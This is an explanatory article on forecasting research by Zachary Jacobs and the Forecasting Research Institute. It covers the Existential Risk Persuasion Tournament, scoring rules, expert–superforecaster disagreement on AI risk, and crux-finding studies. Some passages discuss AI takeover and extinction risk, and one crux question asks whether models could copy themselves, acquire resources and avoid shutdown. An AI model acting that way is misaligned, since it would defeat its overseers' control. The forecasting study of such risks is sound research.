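# Zachary Jacobs on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and forecasting by language models

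## Zachary Jacobs's research and the basic terms of forecasting

Zachary Jacobs is a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions about high-stakes events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his political forecasting tournaments, co-founded the institute and is its chief scientist. According to the institute's *About FRI*, its staff assemble panels of experts and skilled forecasters, work on methods for questions that are hard to forecast, and estimate the effects of different policies. Jacobs has co-authored the institute's main studies of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated the chances of global disaster from June to October 2022. He is also a co-author of ForecastBench, an ongoing test of how well language models predict events. A language model is an AI system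 that learns from text and can answer a question with a probability.

Most of this work concerns the practical problem that governments and donors want to know how likely a catastrophe is this century, but the estimates people give them can't be checked for decades.

### Jacobs's publications and his part in them

Jacobs has been at the Forecasting Research Institute since its launch, when it named a core team of six: Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Jacobs. Several of them are co-authors on everything he has published there.

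The XPT report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, came out in 2023. Molly Hickman, a data analyst at the institute and a co-author, lists ten authors on her site, with Jacobs third after Karger and Rosenberg. Five of the ten, with Jacobs again third, wrote the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, for the *International Journal of Forecasting*. In it, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that specialists were more pessimistic than generalists, most of all about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

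Two further studies grew out of the dispute over AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people from opposing camps work together for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The participants looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of a larger risk. The institute released the study in March 2024, with Jacobs sixth of seven authors. He is third author on the resulting journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*. For the other study, *Conditional Trees* (August 2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, nearly all specialists in AI or existential risk, to see whether structured interviews produce better cruxes than the questions already popular on forecasting websites. Jacobs is eighth of its nine authors.

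Collaborators from New York University and the University of California, Berkeley, worked on ForecastBench. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave language models, superforecasters and members of the public questions about events that had not yet happened. The conference version (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

Author lists show little about what each person did. The clearest credit to Jacobs is in a post on the XPT's AI forecasts, where Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute thank Jacobs and Hickman for the underlying data analysis. The institute also released its data and code, and the notes to its *xpt-lib* give a staff address under the name Zach for questions about the tournament and the analysis.

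That release contains the anonymised forecasts, a list of the experts with their specialties, the answers to a survey of the public, and the programs that produced the report's results. On some questions, forecasters submitted a median and the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the tournament platform occasionally logged these a few seconds apart. The code corrects for this, but in doing so leaves out a handful of valid forecasts.

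The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, for the study of the AI dispute, has the same contact address. But Rosenberg and colleagues thank Page Hedley for data analysis in that study's acknowledgements, so the address is weak evidence of who analysed the data. ForecastBench lists Karger, Houtan Bastani and Chen Yueh-Han as equal contributors, but not Jacobs.

Jacobs's public views on AI risk and forecasting are those in his joint papers. The long interview about the tournament, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, is with Karger, the institute's research director. The XPT's headline figures for the chance of human extinction summarise participants' estimates. Jacobs and his co-authors collected and analysed those estimates, but do not necessarily agree with any of them.

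### Probability forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, to a question with a definite answer. For example, McCaslin and colleagues asked whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. "Will AI turn out badly?" is too vague, because two people could see the same events and disagree about the answer. Forecasters say that a question "resolves" when its answer is known.

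Once it has resolved, anyone can score the forecast. The usual measure in this research is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives an event 80%:

- If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

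A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each one, whatever happens, so 0.25 is the score of someone with no information. The average over many questions matters more than any single score. A forecaster who says 80% ten times, and sees eight of the ten events happen, averages (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The two misses account for four fifths of that score because squaring gives confident errors much more weight.

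The rule also rewards honesty. Let p be the probability that a forecaster really believes and f the one she reports. The score she should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what she reports. The first is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. If she thinks an event is 70% likely, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper".

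Calibration is a narrower quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, the ones she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. She can be well calibrated and still know very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose her neighbour looks at the sky and says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. He is just as well calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.09. Assessing calibration also takes many resolved forecasts, since one day's weather cannot show whether "30%" was right.

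To summarize many people's answers to the same question, FRI mostly reports the median, which is the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest. If five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 1%. The mean is above 13%, nearly all of it due to one person. The median keeps a single extreme answer from distorting the group's figure, but it also hides the fact that one member in five thinks the disaster is more likely than not. This matters for very small probabilities, where members of one group can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

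### Superforecasters and domain experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions about world politics and economics, and the organisers scored the forecasts as the questions resolved. A small share of the volunteers did much better than the rest and kept doing so in later rounds, which would be hard to explain by luck. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described them in *Superforecasting* (2015). These superforecasters were generalists, and most of the questions that earned them the name resolved within about two years. The term is now a trademark of the company Good Judgment Inc., though researchers use it a little more loosely. Of the eight "superforecasters" who rated questions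 for McCaslin and colleagues, seven had the official label and the eighth had a comparable record without it.

In these studies, a domain expert is someone the organisers recruited for specialist knowledge of a risk such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Who counts as one depends on the question, so for the XPT's questions about AI, Hadshar uses "domain experts" to mean only the participants who specialised in AI.

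So there are different reasons to take each group's forecasts seriously. An AI researcher may understand the systems far better than any generalist and still have no scored record of prediction. A superforecaster has that record, but built it on matters like elections and ceasefires. Waiting would settle a disagreement between them about next year's inflation, but the XPT mostly concerned disagreements for which waiting is hardly an option.

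### Why long-run risk is hard to forecast

Tetlock's early tournaments worked because forecasters could see the results and adjust, and the organisers learned whom to trust. Three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why this breaks down for threats to humanity's survival. They describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act, while the questions that resolve quickly have a debatable connection to the disaster. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT's early forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and all 38 were short-term.

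Missing feedback may also change how people reason. In their journal paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest, as an explanation that fits their data, that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely the more distant the risk of an embarrassing result. If they are right, a forecast for 2100 is worse than one for next year both because the distant future is harder to predict and because the forecaster has less reason to be careful.

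Forecasters of existential risk also lack a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. A forecaster estimating the chance of a coup can begin by counting past coups. Humans have never gone extinct and machines have never taken over, so there are no past cases to count. People use analogies instead, and their estimates depend heavily on which analogy they choose. In *Roots of Disagreement*, Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are facts about the past, but neither provides a base rate for AI, and calculation can't settle which is the right starting point.

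The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Suppose one person puts the chance of some catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and another at 0.1%, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference is about an eightieth of the difference between the scores for saying 60% and 61% about an event that then happens. Telling the two forecasters apart by results would take something like a thousand independent cases, in which the first would expect ten catastrophes and the second would expect one, but this century provides only one case. Karger and colleagues recognised the problem in their 2022 paper. They wanted scoring rules that reward fine distinctions among tiny probabilities, and practice in simulated worlds at judging chances below 1%.

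It may be reasonable to trust the people who do best on short-term questions, but this assumes that their skill carries over to long-term ones, which nobody has been able to test. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters are accurate in technical fields like AI, over long horizons, or on events unlike those in their past. A record on two-year questions surely counts for something, but even a flawless one would not show how accurate a superforecaster will be on an eighty-year question about a technology that does not yet exist.

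A harsher objection is that accuracy falls to the level of chance so quickly that long-range forecasting is a waste of effort. Karger and colleagues replied in a 2022 paper that moderately short-sighted forecasters can still be useful, because they can watch for early signs and prompt small corrections in policy. They proposed clusters of near-term indicators, each with its own link to the distant outcome and little overlap with the others. One example used signs that experts had picked in 2015 as precursors of AI upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. They concede that such a cluster helps only if the indicators are in fact precursors. Judging that in advance requires a long-run forecast.

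Their other proposal was "reciprocal scoring", in which organisers split accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. Feedback then takes days, even for a question about the year 2050. The authors argue that if the teams cannot collude and lazy guessing is not rewarded, each forecaster's best strategy is to work out the most sensible answer and expect other careful people to arrive at it too. The method measures "intersubjective accuracy", or skill at predicting other participants' forecasts, so it cannot detect an error that all the participants share. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well on it also predict short-range events well, but no one yet knows whether that holds for long-range events. The XPT still used it for forecasts beyond 2030 because there were no outcomes to score them by.

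## What experts and superforecasters predicted in the tournament

The XPT's organisers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other to change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute later explained that the organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions is associated with any particular view of long-term risk. They therefore needed experts and superforecasters to answer the same questions in one tournament, with some reason to listen to each other.

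### How the tournament worked

Tetlock's team advertised for participants in the spring of 2022. Some experts came through an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long made preventing human extinction a priority. The team also approached organisations that work on existential risk. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but that must be a slip, because her own tables count 88 superforecasters.

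Each participant first forecast alone. In the second stage, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and new forecasts. Participants made their final forecasts in a fourth stage, which closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament had 59 questions, many of them for several dates, which is presumably why the institute counts 172.

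Each team wrote up its main arguments on a shared page, but members submitted separate forecasts and didn't have to agree. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so in principle a participant had nothing to gain from talking teammates into a worse forecast.

For years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring instead of outcomes. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. If the superforecasters' median for some disaster is 0.4% and the experts' is 3%, a participant who predicted 0.5% and 4% gets a better score than one who predicted 5% and 10%, regardless of what either believes about the disaster.

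Evidence for reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting their peers' forecasts, includes an experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021). They randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and had others predict checkable outcomes under an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group that felt accountable to neither kind of score. Predicting their peers therefore seems to make forecasters think about as carefully as predicting real outcomes does, at least on questions whose answers can be checked.

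### The forecasts for 2100

In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. These totals cover every cause, so they don't fall within any single specialty. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the expert figures include all the experts in the project.

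Participants estimated the total risk separately instead of adding up their answers for each cause. The superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction is about twice the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters. Medians don't have to add up, and some participants may have had other causes in mind, but the gap is still a reason not to read too much into the exact figures.

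For individual causes, the fairest comparison is between the superforecasters and the specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% (30 AI experts) |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% (13 nuclear experts) |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (29 AI experts) |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% (13 nuclear experts) |
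| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% (biorisk experts) |

In percentage points, the gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI, at almost ten points for catastrophe. As a ratio, the gap on extinction was widest for biorisk, where the experts' forecasts were a hundred times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for the AI experts and about seven times for the nuclear experts.

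That last ratio deserves little weight. The tournament's funders worried that open discussion of pathogens might help someone to misuse them, so the organisers moved the pathogen questions into one-off surveys before and after the tournament, and nobody debated them in teams. Only 14 biorisk experts answered the first survey and 7 the second. The superforecasters put the chance of a pathogen catastrophe at about 1.8%, split almost evenly between engineered and natural diseases. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups thought biorisk the least likely of the three human-made dangers to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The table is consistent with this for superforecasters but not for the specialists' extinction forecasts, though these come from different small panels.

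Nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at twice the superforecasters' figure, and the two groups differed much more on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that they disagreed less about the chance of nuclear war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Forecasters also disagreed about the base rate, despite almost 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons. The most common answer was zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Experts' forecasts also varied with their field. The median for nuclear extinction was 0.19% among experts from other fields and 0.7% among generalists in existential risk.

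The AI experts and the superforecasters differed most, in proportional terms, about AI risk in the near future. The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. The experts' estimate was 200 times higher for 2030, about 37 times higher for 2050 and 8 times higher for 2100. In percentage points, the gap grew over the same period.

Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, Hadshar reports. But in a survey after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing efforts, they put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar tentatively suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin even though it deserved less in total.

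### Persuasion and intersubjective accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds, despite the money offered for persuading others. It also found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for biorisk and nuclear weapons too. Knowing a lot about machine learning gives no particular insight into missiles or viruses, so the pattern may reflect a general outlook, which the follow-up study of AI risk investigated.

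The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks for every cause, though this pattern is harder to interpret. Hadshar compares the top fifth on this measure with their full groups. Among AI experts, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% for the full group and 0.24% for the top fifth. Among superforecasters, the medians were 0.38% and 0.088%. The top fifth of the AI experts was five people, so one or two different answers could have changed their median a lot.

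If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the distant future, the superforecasters' lower estimates deserve more weight. But superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts; they did no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. That familiarity could explain their higher scores even if the two skills are unrelated.

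People may also assume that others think as they do. In the journal version of the report, Karger and his co-authors found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. When most participants give low forecasts, this habit lowers the scores of worried participants more than those of relaxed ones, whoever turns out to be right about 2100. The result is good evidence of how well participants knew each other's views, but it would be weak evidence about the risks themselves even if the top group had many more than five experts.

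### Objections to the design

About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Yet the final medians for nuclear catastrophe cover 88 superforecasters and at least 58 experts, so they appear to include the last forecasts of people who had already left. Those people could no longer be persuaded, so including them would make opinions look more fixed than they were. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that dropout contributed to the lack of agreement but that other causes mattered more, including biases on both sides. The most active participants changed their forecasts little, which supports that view.

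Dropout may also have changed the makeup of the expert group. Another commenter argued that it is normal for superforecasters to sign up for months of forecasting but unusual for experts with day jobs, so the experts who joined and stayed were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI is dangerous. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because the participants weren't given a personality test.

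Recruitment is a more concrete worry. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute does not claim that its experts represent their fields, and it expects its biorisk experts to be more worried than, say, the people at a global health security conference. The sample probably pushes the expert figures for AI upwards, but the tournament offers no way to measure how far. Recruitment explains the nuclear forecasts less well. The philosopher Toby Ord, a prominent figure in the movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1% in *The Precipice* (2020). The XPT's nuclear experts put extinction alone at 0.55%, so they can't simply have been repeating the movement's best-known estimate.

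Some participants blamed the format. The debate took place in writing, with people replying whenever they had time, and one participant doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. He had wanted a chat server and calls to discuss the disagreements. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. He had a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and thought teams of three to five would have worked better. A superforecaster who took part felt that the discussion added little after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

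In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger replied that critics can always say this about such research, and that they should name the limiting factor. In the follow-up on AI, people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments, yet barely converged. He sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. This is a fair reply to the complaint about effort, but the XPT's own debates may still have been worse than they needed to be.

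In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, each a drop by a factor of more than 500,000.

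The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which caused the effect. Either way, the public's 5% can't be a settled belief, and the experts' 6% may not be one either. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity beneath its announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect could matter enormously. A thousandfold reduction, for example, would turn the superforecasters' 1% into 1 in 100,000.

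The tournament's background notes on AI risk could have anchored forecasters, because they listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. But the superforecasters ended up far below 5%, so the notes can't have anchored everyone. Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low. He still thinks it is important to document them and compare them with each other. A comparison between experts and superforecasters is less affected by this problem than an absolute figure, but only if the wording of the questions affects both groups about equally.

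The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes open reviews of research, commissioned two anonymous evaluations of the 2023 report. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) appeared in July and The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) in August. The organisation later used a language model, Claude 4.5, to compare the report with the journal version. That comparison, *Deep Analysis*, lists data sharing, the framing of the questions and the definition of expertise among the evaluators' concerns. According to the comparison, some revisions might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the authors had not taken up several major suggestions, such as more statistical metrics and inference. Nobody has verified these findings. The Unjournal acknowledged that the model or the evaluators could be wrong, or that the changes weren't warranted,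 and invited the authors to respond.

### What the authors want the numbers for

Karger presents forecasting as one way among others to approach these risks. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that policymakers already rely on forecasts without stating them. People at a congressional hearing on AI assume that the danger is large enough to discuss, but hardly anyone there gives a starting probability. If forecasts from experts and from accurate forecasters are published, a critic can say how far she disagrees with each group and why, even if both are wrong. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, and central banks follow how their expectations change. Karger would like to track beliefs about existential risk, and about which policies would reduce it, in the same way.

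The Forecasting Research Institute has a large set of forecasts by the same people for 2024, 2030 and 2050. It also plans to check over the coming decades whether those who were accurate about 2024 are accurate about the later dates.

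## Why the two groups kept disagreeing about AI, and how their early forecasts turned out

Forecasts barely moved in four months, which would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians, who revise each belief by exactly as much as new evidence warrants. In their journal paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasts changed so little because participants looked for confirming evidence, especially on questions whose answers were far in the future.

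Two patterns in the data fit this explanation. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. The overestimates look like a bias, but the extreme long-range forecasts could be unbiased. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities, and expects that in the 2040s, should give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

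Both patterns concern the worried participants. The same mechanism should affect sceptics too, since an extinction forecast of 0.1% is just as hard to prove wrong before 2100. But the effect would be much harder to detect in sceptics, because their estimates are near zero at every date and have little room to fall. So the evidence doesn't show that only the worried participants reasoned this way.

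### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one on AI from 1 April to 31 May 2023. They chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from XPT participants who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. To find 11 "concerned" participants, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists likely to put the risk above 10%.

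This recruitment created a large gap between the two groups, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided AI researchers or forecasters are in general. People with firm views at either end may also be less likely to change their minds than people in the middle.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason that had little to do with what the sceptics said.

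The researchers considered whether the gap came from poor understanding, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long run, or a deeper difference in outlook.

Some readers of the XPT report had suspected that the disagreement came from poor understanding. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. In the follow-up, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on AI alone and the median concerned participant spent 31. The team moderated about 35 hour-long video calls between opponents and asked each caller to summarise the other's position.

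In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists matched well. The sceptics mainly argued that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned participants attributed much the same points to them. The sceptics could also explain why the concerned participants thought that developers had reasons to be careless and that it was hard to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, which is known as the alignment problem.

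One concerned participant reversed the sceptics' first argument, saying that survival requires many things to go right. Multiplying a chain of probabilities can make either outcome look unlikely, so the forecast depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against a failure of understanding. "Moderate" seems about right, because the researchers judged the match themselves and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

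### How much a crux can settle

If the two groups disagreed about AI risk because they expected different things by 2030, learning what happened by 2030 should reduce their disagreement. The researchers and participants listed about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the existential risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant's risk estimate must be if the event did not happen.

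Suppose a concerned participant puts existential risk at 25%. She thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening, and that her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be 29.7%, because

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

The two possible estimates must average to the present one. If she expected to be less worried on average after learning the answer, she should already be less worried.

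The event can still be informative. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this by the "value of information", which is in effect the expected fall in entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Entropy is zero when a person is certain and highest when her estimate is 50%. With logarithms to base 10, it is 0.2442 at 25%. The two later estimates have an average entropy of 0.2315, weighted by how likely each is, so learning whether the event happens removes about 5% of her uncertainty on average. A typical concerned participant's best question also removed about 5%, and a typical sceptic's removed nearly 10%.

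Reducing one person's uncertainty is different from reducing a disagreement between two people. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers illustrate the question's effect with a typical pair of opponents called Blake and Yael.

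| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive answer would widen the gap between the pair, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would barely change. The gap narrows only if the abilities fail to appear. Blake puts the chance of a positive answer at 15% and Yael puts it at 31.5%, which the researchers combine into about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The published figure is 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. The two figures probably differ slightly because the researchers calculated the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap.

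Even this modest narrowing depends on using the compromise probability. With Yael's own probability of 31.5%, her expected future estimate is the same as today's, and the expected gap hardly changes. The gap shrinks only to the extent that she overestimates the chance of a positive answer.

By the same logic, sceptics who put existential risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. But the researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, so the 5% applies only to a single question, not to everything the world will learn by 2030.

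Both groups would learn most from seeing people they already trusted change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more, and the concerned group if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that trusted people would change their minds only if they had learned something important, though social pressure could have the same effect.

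Several popular subjects of debate were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if they learned that US economic growth averaged 4% or more up to 2030, or that the US government required tests of AI systems before release.

In the 24 interviews for *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues asked which plausible events would change people's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then rated these questions and the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two websites. Of the 13 interview questions in the comparison, nine were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average.

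The method's best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the world responding badly, removed an average of 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. But the websites don't choose questions for this purpose, and ratings from eight fairly sceptical people don't show what everyone would find informative. The method also took a lot of work, and even its best question left over 90% of the uncertainty.

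### The thousand-year view and differences in outlook

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm, including extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

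This comparison both extends the period and broadens the harm, but the longer period probably matters more. When the researchers kept the 2100 deadline and asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 1% and 32%. The later *Risk Analysis* article draws on two studies, and its abstract in the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* describes the same narrowing as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

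Much of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Such displacement wouldn't necessarily be a disaster. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question would cover people who chose to defer to AI advisers that faithfully served their interests.

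It is also unclear why the sceptics expected such capable AI by 2100 but thought humans would stay in control for another three and a half centuries. Some argued that AI would need physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The institute lists the question as a subject for further research.

"Sceptic" is a slightly misleading label, since many in the group found their own estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

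The groups' deeper difference in outlook was partly about starting points and partly about how far to trust an argument with many steps. The sceptics started from the slow pace of past change, and the concerned group from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a theoretical solution. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate of existential risk would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. If METR found evidence of dangerous abilities in real systems, the sceptics' median would rise to 1%.

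This difference weakens the journal paper's explanation. Two people who disagree about how much a theoretical argument is worth can discuss it for months without converging, even if neither is looking for confirmation or trying to avoid embarrassment. Confirmation bias may also have contributed, but the lack of convergence alone isn't enough to tell the two causes apart. The institute also suspects that differences in personality played a part, though nobody tested this. The sceptics met deadlines more reliably and answered more emails, while some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

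### The first 38 results

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored the 38 XPT questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Neither the announcement nor the summary lists individual authors, so it is unclear whether Jacobs worked on the scoring.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

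Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the outcomes of three tests of language models and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
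| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but still did poorly. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% earns a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% earns 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. All four results came largely from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one test of judgement than to four independent ones.

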